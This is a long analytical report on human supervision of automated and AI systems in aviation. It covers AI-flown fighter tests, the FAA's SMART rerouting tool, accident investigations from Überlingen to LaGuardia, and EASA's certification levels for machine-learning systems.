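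The safety pilots couldn't have provided enough protection alone. If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A pilot who waited until they were 2,000 feet apart to decide whether the AI was making a mistake would have been too late. The distance rules and automatic limits created time for supervision by stopping the test before the situation became that urgent.

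Learned agents did this in a real aircraft, which is impressive given how much air, engines and sensors can differ from a simulation. But 21 flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the safety pilots had never needed to disconnect the AI, the true rate of disconnections could have been as high as about one flight in seven, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. The team also changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. These frequent changes helped development, but they meant that the flights didn't all test the same system, so their results are harder to combine as evidence of reliability.

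The safety pilots also had an easier job than airline pilots would, because they knew they were testing an experimental controller, had briefings on what it would attempt, and flew short tests with little to distract them.

In May 2024 the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A while AI controlled it. Testing has also spread to other aircraft. The Air Force started modifying ordinary F-16s for similar tests under a project called VENOM. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let a machine-learning agent called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter in simulated combat beyond visual range, with a safety pilot aboard. At longer range, a safety pilot has more time to judge a manoeuvre, but it is harder to tell whether the tactic behind it makes sense.

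### SMART: people approve the machine's plans

American air traffic control has put AI into service in a very different role. In June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract to build Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, or SMART. The FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes SMART as an addition to a new central system for balancing traffic with capacity.

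The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls SMART a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. SMART predicts where traffic will exceed what airports and airspace can handle. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules and controller staffing, and recommends different routes or departure times, preferably before aircraft take off. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

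Airlines had already used the company's technology for a similar purpose. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes how dispatchers at Alaska Airlines have used its Flyways tool since 2021, choosing from the routes it suggests. An Alaska manager said dispatchers were sceptical at first but changed their minds when they saw the results. Sceptics of SMART question whether a tool that helps one airline can manage all of American airspace. An airline's dispatchers choose routes only for their own flights, whereas a change by the FAA can move congestion from one control centre to another.

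#### Who decides

In *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, Pope (2026) reports that specialists at the SMART centre in Washington review the data and send rerouting recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that handle the airspace, where local managers decide whether to use them. According to Hurt (2026), in *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, recommended reroutes then go to the airlines, which can also decline them.

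This puts people in the loop at several points, and because much of the planning happens before departure, they should have far more time than a pilot responding to TCAS. But if everyone relies on SMART's forecast of a storm, they may all approve the same bad route. A local manager is most useful when they know something that isn't in the data, for example that a sector's staff are all fairly new.

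The controller who will handle the rerouted aircraft may not be one of the people who approve the change. Hurt writes that local controllers can choose to accept recommendations, while Pope says local managers decide. If managers decide, they could accept a plan that sends more traffic into the sector of a controller who is already busy.

#### What the first weeks showed

SMART began operating on 21 September 2026 with flights at the three main airports around Washington, although AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* had reported plans to start with airspace at 24,000 feet and above. The tool reached the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October. On 10 November the FAA announced it was extending SMART to all 22 of the country's en-route centres.

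By then the tool had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, according to FAA figures in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). That comes to about 30 hours of flying and 14,000 gallons in 50 days. The saving is useful, but the trial was small, with fewer than four reroutes a day. The average covers only rerouted flights, so it doesn't show whether the changes delayed other flights.

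Delta told Hurt that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86 per cent. The facilities were evidently willing to use the tool and to reject some of its recommendations. But the figure doesn't show whether the eight they rejected were the bad ones.

None of these figures measures safety. Even if no reroute had contributed to aircraft getting too close in 180 flights, the true rate could still be as high as one in 60. Serious events in air traffic are far rarer than that, so data from the first weeks couldn't have shown even a large change in their frequency.

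SMART could plausibly improve or reduce safety. If it prevents congestion, controllers will have fewer aircraft to manage at the worst moments. But the FAA also wants it to increase capacity. Its chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, told Hurt that better weather information allows flights where the older system would often have ruled them out. This avoids needless delays when the forecast is right, but if it is wrong, aircraft may all need new routes in flight at the same time, through sectors that managers have already filled. EUROCONTROL's rule that centres shouldn't count conflict alerts when setting capacity can't apply to a planning tool, since the tool's purpose is to use capacity better. The FAA would instead need to keep some capacity in reserve for bad forecasts.

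#### What controllers and critics say

Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, welcomed the plan in April 2026, before SMART was in use. Michigan Public (2026) quotes Daniels calling the new technology a "force multiplier" that wouldn't compete with controllers for their jobs. AVweb reports that Daniels was also firm about the controller's role, saying, "Humans will separate airplanes." Other unions are warier, and Hurt reports warnings that modernisation must not diminish human jobs.

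Shortly before the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace", according to Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*. More than two dozen members of Congress thought the rollout was too fast, and in a letter dated 9 October they asked the FAA to pause SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They said they had seen no safety evaluation and had heard from several sources that frontline staff got at most a few days' notice of the launch. They also cited research on automation bias and pointed out that overworked controllers may be especially likely to rely on a machine's advice.

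Some of their questions would be useful for judging any AI assistant. They asked which AI models SMART uses, how it performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and what training the staff received. They also asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records the overrides. Without such a record, the FAA can't learn whether people are catching the tool's mistakes.

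The concern about automation bias is reasonable, but the experiments behind it mostly involved people under time pressure, and having an hour to consider a new route should make checking easier. The extra time won't help much if managers have too many other things to do or can't see what the recommendation left out.

Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that one critic, Representative Don Beyer, felt somewhat reassured after talking with the head of the FAA. But according to Ryan, the November announcement didn't answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool* reported further objections to the national expansion.

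The lawmakers had understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it nationwide, but the FAA announced the expansion after 50. This left less time to find problems and gave up the chance to compare centres that had SMART with centres that didn't. The FAA could have checked how often sectors became overloaded in similar weather, and whether controllers with SMART had to make more last-minute changes. Once every centre has the tool, the FAA can only compare each centre with its own past, when the traffic, staffing and weather were different.

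## What accident investigations show

After a serious accident, investigators combine flight recorder data, radar tracks, radio recordings and interviews, and can often establish to the second what the machines did and what people said. This evidence shows in more detail than any other kind how people and machines fail together. In the five cases below, all the machines followed rules that engineers had written, and someone responsible for catching the problem didn't catch it soon enough.

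### Überlingen: opposite instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard collided over southern Germany after converging at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while covering two workstations. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the conflict alerts on the controller's screen. A neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe got an alert 128 seconds before the collision, but according to Aviation Safety Network, its controller couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

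Both aircraft had TCAS, the onboard system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The last 50 seconds went as follows.

| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS traffic warning | TCAS traffic warning |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS instruction to climb | TCAS instruction to descend |
| 34 | | Crew disconnects the autopilot and descends |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
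| 22 | | TCAS instruction to descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew reports "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS instruction to climb faster | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's pilots noticed the contradiction. In the cockpit recording transcribed by the German accident bureau, BFU, one says "It says climb" and another replies "He is guiding us down". They followed the controller. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

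Either instruction could have prevented the collision if it had been the only one given. The Boeing had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so the Tupolev would have passed safely above it by staying level. The controller didn't know that the Boeing was also descending, because TCAS doesn't send its instructions to the control centre.

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives two immediate causes: controllers noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew against the TCAS instruction. It lists as systemic causes that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. A second source of advice is dangerous if nobody has decided in advance which source the pilot should obey. According to FlightGlobal's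 *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, EUROCONTROL was clear by the time BFU's report came out that TCAS instructions take priority over almost everything except avoiding the ground.

### Air France 447: a takeover without an explanation

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. Without consistent airspeed readings, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

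If the pilots had kept the pitch and thrust roughly where they were, the aircraft would very probably have flown steadily until the speed readings returned, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned a stall. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and couldn't work out what was happening either.

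The stall warning then became misleading. When the indicated speed was below 60 knots, its software rejected the measurements it needed, because they are unreliable at such speeds. The stalled aircraft's indicated speed fell below this limit, so the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

This crew had much more time than the 10 seconds pilots had in the cargo-shift experiment, but the crew did not understand the situation. The disconnection gave them control of the aircraft without making clear what had failed, what still worked, or that the safest response was to change almost nothing.

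### Asiana 214: a mode that left the speed alone

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high on a visual approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying was an experienced captain but new to the 777, and an instructor sat in the other seat. At about 1,600 feet, the pilot selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change", and the aircraft started to climb towards a higher altitude set earlier. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

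In that combination, the autothrottle went into a "hold" mode. It was still switched on, but it left the thrust levers where they were and no longer controlled the speed. The speed fell from the target of 137 knots to 103. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but didn't try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet. The tail hit the sea wall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

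*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a study from the US research organisation MITRE, quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) finding on an Asiana accident. The probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, monitored the speed inadequately and abandoned the landing too late. The contributing factors begin with the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. They also include poor crew communication, the pilot's training, the instructor's supervision and fatigue.

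The pilots could have caught the problem by checking the airspeed, so the NTSB's emphasis on monitoring is fair. But they had a reason not to check, since the autothrottle normally keeps the speed safe. A pilot who believes a machine is doing a job won't take over, however good their manual skills are.

Pilots probably underreport such misunderstandings. Gawron quotes a 1996 FAA review in which pilots' unawareness of the automation's mode was a factor in only 6 per cent of reports, compared with 28 per cent for incorrect settings. According to the review, the first figure may be low because it is hard to report something you weren't aware of.

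### The 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down, pause when the pilot corrected it, and then push again.

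Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement within seconds and counter it, if necessary by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the faulty sensor, which would also set off a stall warning and make the speed and altitude displays disagree. Pilots' manuals didn't explain MCAS.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew encountered this fault on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor and landed safely. They left some of what had happened out of the maintenance log, and the aircraft flew again the next morning with the same faulty sensor. The next captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who countered it less, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

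After that crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for switching off the motor. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched the motor off but couldn't turn the manual wheel against the air loads at high speed. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Key.Aero's *Aviation safety*.

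The pilots were supposed to be a backup for the single sensor, but the sensor failure that caused the dangerous movement also set off alarms that made the movement harder to diagnose. Multiplying the chance of a sensor failure by the usual chance of pilot error would therefore have greatly underestimated the risk. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act, so it depends less on pilots intervening quickly.

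### LaGuardia: a silent alert and a red light

At 23:37 on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet from Montreal hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. The truck was leading a convoy of seven vehicles to another aircraft, whose crew had declared an emergency. This account comes from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) and its earlier briefing.

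| Seconds left | Tower and truck | Jet |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | Tower clears the jet to land | Five miles out, at 1,900 feet |
| 97 | Another transmission drowns out the convoy's first call | At 1,180 feet |
| 33 | Red lights come on at the crossing; truck is stationary | At 287 feet |
| 20 | Controller clears the convoy to cross | At 130 feet |
| 17 | Truck starts moving | At 87 feet |
| 9 | Controller tells the truck to stop | About to touch down |
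| 4 | Controller repeats the order; truck is doing 29 mph | Braking |
| 3 | Red lights go out | Braking |
| 0 | Collision | Still doing 104 mph |

#### Why the alert was silent

LaGuardia's surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines radar with transponder signals to show controllers where everything is on the ground. It sounds an alarm when it predicts a collision, but to do that it needs a reliable track of both the aircraft and the vehicle.

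None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, so the system could detect them only by radar. They were so close together that their radar returns kept merging and separating. The display showed two targets near the crossing instead of seven, and the software couldn't form a track that it could match against the jet's. The NTSB report describes no broken part and notes that technicians had done the weekly maintenance the day before.

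The weakness was known. FOD News, a trade site, reports that in May 2025 the FAA recommended transmitters for vehicles at airports with this system. The FAA had also told airports that federal money was available to help buy them, according to the Associated Press' *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck to cross*. But it had not made them compulsory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Collision at LaGuardia Airport Spotlights Longstanding Concerns Over Runway Safety* (2026).

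It isn't certain that an alarm would have prevented the collision, and NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the question needed more work. About seven seconds before impact, the truck crossed the line where vehicles must hold. An alarm triggered by that crossing would have sounded after the controller had noticed the danger and told the truck to stop. An alarm triggered when the truck started moving could have gained several seconds.

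#### Why the truck kept going

LaGuardia also has red lights in the pavement that warn vehicles not to enter a runway. Eggert, Howes and colleagues, in *Operational Evaluation of Runway Status Lights*, describe such lights as an independent backup for when controllers and pilots make mistakes. ASDE-X controls the lights too, but they worked because switching them on required only the jet's track. They were red when the controller cleared the truck and stayed red until it reached the edge of the runway. They then went out, as they are designed to do two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches each crossing.

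The firefighters therefore faced a conflict like the one at Überlingen, with a controller telling them to go while automated lights signaled them to stop. Both times, people followed the controller. Safety consultant John Cox told the Associated Press (2026) that the truck should never have entered against the lights. Former investigator Jeff Guzzetti said the lights may have been hard to see in the dark on wet pavement. The NTSB hasn't yet said whether the crew saw them.

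The controller didn't make clear whom the first call to stop was for. The firefighter operating the truck's water turret heard "stop stop stop", but didn't realise it was meant for them until the controller said "Truck 1". By then the truck was on the runway. The truck positions given by the NTSB suggest that it could have stopped in time if the driver had braked at the first call, though Cox doubted this. Interpolating between those positions puts the truck about 300 feet from the runway at the first call, moving at about 20 mph. Even with a three-second reaction time and gentle braking at 0.3g, it would have stopped in less than 200 feet.

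Two other safeguards were present. A tablet in the truck showed nearby aircraft and could warn of an approaching runway, but it couldn't predict a collision. The jet's pilots could in principle have heard the truck's request and the clearance, since their cockpit recorder picked up both, but they were about to land, and the recording can't show whether they took the words in.

#### Staffing and the state of the investigation

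Two controllers were in the tower, the normal number for that shift, and each had at least 18 years of experience. One was coordinating the response to the other aircraft's emergency, so the controller in charge of the runway was giving instructions on both the runway and the ground frequencies. Delays had pushed traffic after 10 p.m. to more than double the scheduled level, according to the Associated Press.

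In August, an unnamed official said that two more controllers had left about an hour early that night, although their shifts ran past the time of the crash (Funk, 2026, *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early*). Former officials told Funk that controllers across the country do this when a required break falls at the end of a shift. If the two had stayed, they might have been on a break, but their colleagues could have called them back.

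The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and Funk expects the investigation to run into 2027. Meanwhile, a Senate bill would make the FAA review how airports operate vehicles, train drivers and use safety technology (Walsh (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Targets Airport Surface Safety*). Three airports in Phoenix plan to study a Honeywell system for ground vehicles that was designed to warn pilots directly of a collision on the runway (Daleo (2026), in *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles*). A warning that goes straight to the driver or pilot would save the seconds that a controller needs to hear an alarm, understand it and speak.

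### The count of 26 accidents

Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a study by Gawron that found 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013, in which pilots had serious trouble understanding the automation. The number matches a table in Gawron's study with 26 entries for those years.

The table doesn't support such a precise description. Its entries are described in the title as "examples" of incidents and accidents. In seven of them, the aircraft never hit anything or left the runway. For example, an Airbus A320 nearly descended to the ground three miles short of Gatwick in 1988. One is a fatal Airbus test flight, not an airline flight. Twenty-four of the 26 date from 1996 or earlier, probably because Gawron took most of them from the FAA's 1996 review. Air France 447 falls within the period but isn't on the list, and neither is Überlingen.

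The figure therefore shows that pilots have misunderstood automation in many ways and on many types of aircraft. It isn't a complete count, and dividing it by the number of flights wouldn't give an accident rate.

By contrast, *A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* found that in NTSB records for 1983 to 1999, automation problems made no statistically significant contribution to the total number of accidents, while mechanical problems did (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence that automation was harmless, because a regression on about 16 yearly totals could easily miss a real effect. The result also depends on how investigators classified each accident, and they may have recorded confusion about the autopilot as pilot error.

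### Hindsight

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The LaGuardia table draws on the jet's recorders, tracking data from the truck, radio recordings and surveillance video, and nobody had all of that at the time. The clearance at 20 seconds looks like an obvious blunder in the table, but the controller had two radio frequencies to handle, an emergency at the terminal and a display showing two of the seven vehicles. The controller had also cleared the jet to land almost two minutes earlier.

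In hindsight, people also focus on whoever acted last. After Überlingen, a man who had lost his family in the collision blamed the controller and killed him. The systemic causes BFU identified concerned the controller's employer and the bodies that wrote the TCAS rules. At LaGuardia, the FAA is seeking to discipline the two controllers who left early. If leaving early is as common as former officials say, punishing two people won't show how many other towers are short of staff at night. Homendy warned against "pointing fingers at controllers".

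Putting other competent people in the same position without warning is one way to limit hindsight bias. Casner and colleagues did something close to this in a simulator test, and nearly all the pilots followed false airspeed readings. The scenario differed from Air France 447's, but the result makes it harder to blame that accident on an unusually poor crew.

### The flights that ended safely

To judge how dangerous a design is, investigators also need to examine flights on which the same thing went wrong but the crew recovered. Gawron's table includes a few such flights.

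In June 1990, a pilot approaching San Diego in an A320 meant to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees but instead set a descent rate of 3,000 feet per minute. The crew caught the error, but only after descending well below the minimum altitude. In January 1992, another A320 crew apparently made the same mistake near Strasbourg, setting 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and crashed. At a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent requires only about 800 feet per minute. Near Moscow in 1991, an A310 crew pushed the nose down while the autopilot was raising it, and regained control after several extreme swings. An A300 crew at Nagoya in 1994 got into a similar conflict with the autopilot and crashed.

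A regulator who had studied the San Diego and Moscow flights thoroughly could have learned about both problems before anyone died. But two pairs of flights can't show how often crews recover.

Runway records are better. The Congressional Research Service reports about 1,700 cases a year in the United States in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was on a runway by mistake, in a system with more than 20 million commercial flights. Over five years, a collision was narrowly avoided in 26 cases, and another 52 had a significant potential for one. Together these made up less than 1 per cent of cases. The LaGuardia accident shows only that ASDE-X can fail when vehicles don't have transponders. To judge the system fairly, the FAA would have to go through the recorded runway cases, count how often it gave a timely alert and how often it gave none, and record whether the vehicles had transponders.

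The 737 MAX is unusual because the number of airline flights with the same fault is known. A false sensor reading triggered MCAS on three flights, and two of them crashed. With only three flights, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate at which crews would lose control runs from about 9 to 99 per cent. This is still enough to reject the assumption that pilots would nearly always cope. If crews had failed only one time in 100, the chance of at least two failures in three flights would have been about 1 in 3,400.

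Accidents can disprove a strong claim about human backup even when they can't be used to measure how good the backup is. They are much weaker evidence for comparing two designs, because automation that confuses more crews can still reduce accidents overall.

### What carries over to learned systems

None of these systems used machine learning, but the human problems didn't depend on how the software was built. A pilot who thinks a machine is controlling the speed will stop watching the speed, whether the machine uses written rules or a neural network. Endsley cites a review which found that two of the biggest factors in automation accidents and incidents were poor understanding of the automation and poor visibility of what it was doing. Both are likely to be worse with machine-learning systems, whose developers may be unable to explain the behaviour as simply as Boeing could have explained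 the 777's "hold" mode.

The remedy from Überlingen, always following TCAS, applies less well to learned assistants. It is a good rule for TCAS because the system does one narrow job, coordinates the two aircraft, and uses information that pilots usually can't check in time. A learned assistant that suggests routes or airports may be excellent in some conditions and poor in others, so a rule to always follow the assistant, or always follow the controller, would be unsafe. Designers would have to specify which one has priority for each type of decision.

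The absence of an alarm could also become harder to interpret. ASDE-X gave no alarm because it had no reliable track, and the Airbus's stall warning stopped because its software had rejected the data. In both cases, the silence was indistinguishable from the silence of a safe situation. A learned detector might even report a clear runway with high confidence, leaving no missing or flickering target to make a controller suspicious. It should at least have a separate indication for "unable to track", and the developers should test whether that indication appears when radar returns merge.

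Engineers designed MCAS to use one sensor, and anyone with the specification could have spotted this before the first flight. A neural network with access to both sensors might still rely almost entirely on one if the two always agreed in its training data. Developers can look for this by feeding the network false values from each sensor in turn. They would also have to test combinations of conditions, since a network might handle either sensor failing but not a failed sensor in heavy rain.

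Investigators would also need different records for a learned system. With conventional software, they can read the code to find out why it acted as it did. With a learned system, they would need to replay the event and change one input at a time, which requires the exact version that was running and all the inputs it received, including camera images or audio. Today's flight recorders store selected measurements and cockpit sound, which would often not be enough.

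## What certification rules require of the human role

Before a manufacturer can put a new system on an airliner, it has to convince a regulator that the system is safe enough. To do so, it often claims that a pilot or controller will catch the system's mistakes. Boeing's argument for MCAS relied on such a claim about pilots, and the claim was wrong. European and American regulators are now working out what evidence to demand about the human role when a system is built with machine learning.

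### The European levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they leave to the operator. It published most of the scheme in March 2024, in the second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning. The scheme starts from the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues separated: gathering information, interpreting it, deciding and acting. The *Concept Paper* didn't include Level 0, but EASA included it when it described the scheme in September 2026.

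| Level | What the AI does | Operator's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | No direct contact with the AI | Processing sensor data |
| 1A: augmentation | Helps gather and interpret information | Full | Checking a planned climb for conflicts |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the operator choose | Full | Suggesting diversion airports |
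| 2A: cooperation | Acts, and may decide, under the operator's direction | Full | Detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft |
| 2B: collaboration | Decides and acts with some independence | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts by itself | Limited, after an alert | One person supervising a fleet of drones |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no operator involved | None | Fully autonomous flight |

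A system's level depends on the most it can do, so the level stays the same throughout a flight. Developers who are unsure which of two levels applies should assume the higher one.

The boundary between 1B and 2A can depend on a small design choice. If an assistant suggests a turn and the controller radios it to the pilot, the assistant is at Level 1B. If the controller approves the turn and the assistant transmits it, that is normally Level 2A. The 2024 paper isn't entirely consistent on this, because it also allows some automatic action at Level 1.

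Level 2A covers both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements. In the invented tower assistant example, more wrong changes took effect when the controller had to veto them than when the controller had to approve them. Both designs could be Level 2A, so a regulator who knew only the level would miss this difference.

Kaliardos objected to tying requirements to levels of automation for a similar reason. EASA partly avoids the problem by also classifying systems by how much harm a failure could cause. A Level 1A display can therefore face strict requirements if a pilot who believed a wrong reading would crash.

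### Cooperation and collaboration

EASA uses "human-AI teaming" for both halves of Level 2, cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the AI helps the operator reach the operator's own goal, the designers divide the tasks in advance, and the AI mainly has to report what it has decided or done. In collaboration, the operator and the AI share a goal, keep each other informed and can reassign tasks during the operation.

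In EASA's example of collaboration during a descent, the AI controls speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. Tasks can pass between them, but only one of them can hold a given task at a time.

Assigning every task to a pilot or an automated system is just as important. On the Asiana flight into San Francisco, the pilots believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, but it wasn't, and neither were they. The more flexibly tasks are shared, the more often this can happen.

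### One assistant for controllers

EASA gives conflict detection and resolution as an example of Level 2A in air traffic control. A machine-learning assistant might predict that two airliners will come too close in six minutes, select a 15-degree left turn for one of them, and send the instruction by data link unless the controller cancels it. The objectives in the 2024 paper show what its developer would have to consider.

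#### Cross-checks and vetoes

Where procedures require someone to validate a decision, the assistant must ask the controller for a cross-check. EASA models this on the "two man rule", under which a second person checks certain actions before they happen. At Level 2A, the controller must also get feedback early enough to double-check or veto anything the assistant decides.

The time available has to suit the amount of information and the urgency of the action. If the turn must begin four minutes before the predicted conflict, the controller has at most two minutes to examine it and may spend most of that time talking to other aircraft. The assistant should therefore choose a suitable way to get the controller's attention, such as a visual signal when the radio is busy.

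EASA doesn't set a minimum time for the check or specify what share of wrong turns controllers must catch. A developer could give controllers a cancel button and two minutes without knowing whether they would reject half of the wrong turns or nearly all of them. In the diversion trial by Zhang and colleagues, fewer than half of the pilots who saw a flawed recommendation rejected it.

#### Shared situation awareness

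To be a Level 2B collaborator, the assistant would need to keep its own picture of the traffic and share the relevant parts with the controller. EASA calls this picture a "situation representation" to avoid personifying AI. The assistant should also be able to identify a poor strategy, propose a better one with reasons, and accept the controller's refusal.

EASA wants the shared picture of the situation to reflect the operator's, and wants the system to be able to change its own picture when the operator asks. This is useful when the controller has information the assistant lacks, such as a pilot's recent report of a radio problem, but dangerous when the controller is wrong. If the controller believes an aircraft is descending to 34,000 feet but the pilot read back 33,000, an assistant that adopts the controller's version can no longer warn that the aircraft will go lower.

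A safer design would record the controller's correction but keep showing any evidence against it. The developer would then have to test cases where the controller is wrong as well as cases where the assistant is wrong.

#### When to explain

An explanation can come before, during or after an action. In EASA's example, an AI that can lower an aircraft's landing gear should notify the crew first, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency that leaves no time to read, the explanation can come afterwards. Operators also draw on what they learned about the system in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

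Before the 15-degree turn, the controller needs to know which two aircraft are in conflict and how far apart they will be after it. The controller can check this short explanation against the radar, whichever method the assistant used to find the solution. A longer explanation of why the assistant chose a turn over a descent can be available on request.

EASA's advice on how much detail a system should show could make automation bias worse. EASA suggests that an operator who trusts the system may accept less detail, while one who distrusts it may ask for more. A controller who trusted the assistant too much would then see the least evidence against it. The developer should set a minimum level of detail that always appears, including anything important that the assistant left out.

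The explanation must also be valid. EASA states this as an objective but doesn't say how to demonstrate it, which is a serious gap for neural networks.

#### Confidence and operating limits

The assistant must estimate a confidence level for each output and monitor whether that level and its own performance stay within set limits. It must also check that its inputs are within its operational design domain. The controller's training must cover how to respond to warnings from these monitors.

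Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 turns, of which 20 are wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful. If 15 of the wrong turns are among those 100, the controller can find most of the errors by carefully checking only the marked turns. But the other five look trustworthy because they are unmarked, so the controller may check them less than if the assistant had marked nothing. If the wrong turns were spread evenly, only two would be marked, and the marks would not help the controller find errors.

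EASA requires both the range and the distribution of the inputs to be monitored. A range check tests whether today's wind and number of aircraft are each within the limits covered in training. Both values could pass even if the training data never included such strong winds and such heavy traffic together. The developer therefore needs to define which combinations the assistant can handle. A gradual change in the mix of traffic is harder to see on any single flight, so someone also has to review records from many flights.

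#### Managing errors

EASA expects AI to change the errors that operators make. Errors of commission should become more likely as systems move from Level 1B to 2A to 2B, because operators will accept more machine decisions without examining them. Operators may also omit a task because they think the AI is doing it. Slips could also matter more, because a controller who approves many actions will sometimes approve the wrong one by accident.

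Under the objectives, developers should design the system to prevent these errors, tolerate those that still happen, and help operators detect and correct them. Developers should also test the design with a broad range of users and make clear which tasks belong to the AI. If an AI replaces one of two people who checked each other's work, the new procedure must be at least as effective as the old one.

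Much of the more detailed advice is about data entry. The system should read an input back, reject letters where it expects numbers, and let the operator enter the value again. These checks would catch a mistyped altitude, but not a controller's mistake in approving a plausible turn that puts the aircraft in the path of another. EASA identifies the second kind of error as a growing risk but gives developers less help with it. Kirwan's review questions can reveal such a weakness, but only a trial in which the system gives wrong advice can measure it.

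The developer also has to record enough to reconstruct what the assistant received, what it produced and how the controller responded. For some accidents this could include images of the controller's workstation. An air traffic organisation could use the same records to count how often controllers cancel turns and how often they are right to do so.

### A limit that doesn't depend on the operator

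For now, EASA won't accept learned components in the most critical functions. Aircraft components have assurance levels based on the harm a failure could cause, and A is the strictest. EASA excludes supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, from levels A and B and from the two strictest software levels in air traffic management. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it accepts only level D on aircraft and the comparable level on the ground.

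If a developer can't meet all the objectives on explaining and assuring the model, EASA may want another layer of protection, such as run-time assurance with a conventional backup.

These limits probably protect passengers more than any teaming objective, because they still work when the controller notices nothing. But they depend on classifying the system correctly. If assessors assume that a controller will catch a wrong turn, they will rate the turn as less harmful, and the assistant may qualify for a less strict level. They should therefore ask how severe the failure would be if the controller did nothing.

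European human-factors rules also cover control rooms less fully than cockpits. Designers of large aircraft must already make cockpits usable and help crews manage errors. When EASA published its 2024 paper, no equivalent requirement applied to the design of air traffic management equipment. Air traffic providers had to assess the safety effects of a change on people, but EASA had no general human-factors rule for air traffic management to which it could add provisions on AI.

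### From guidance to proposed rules

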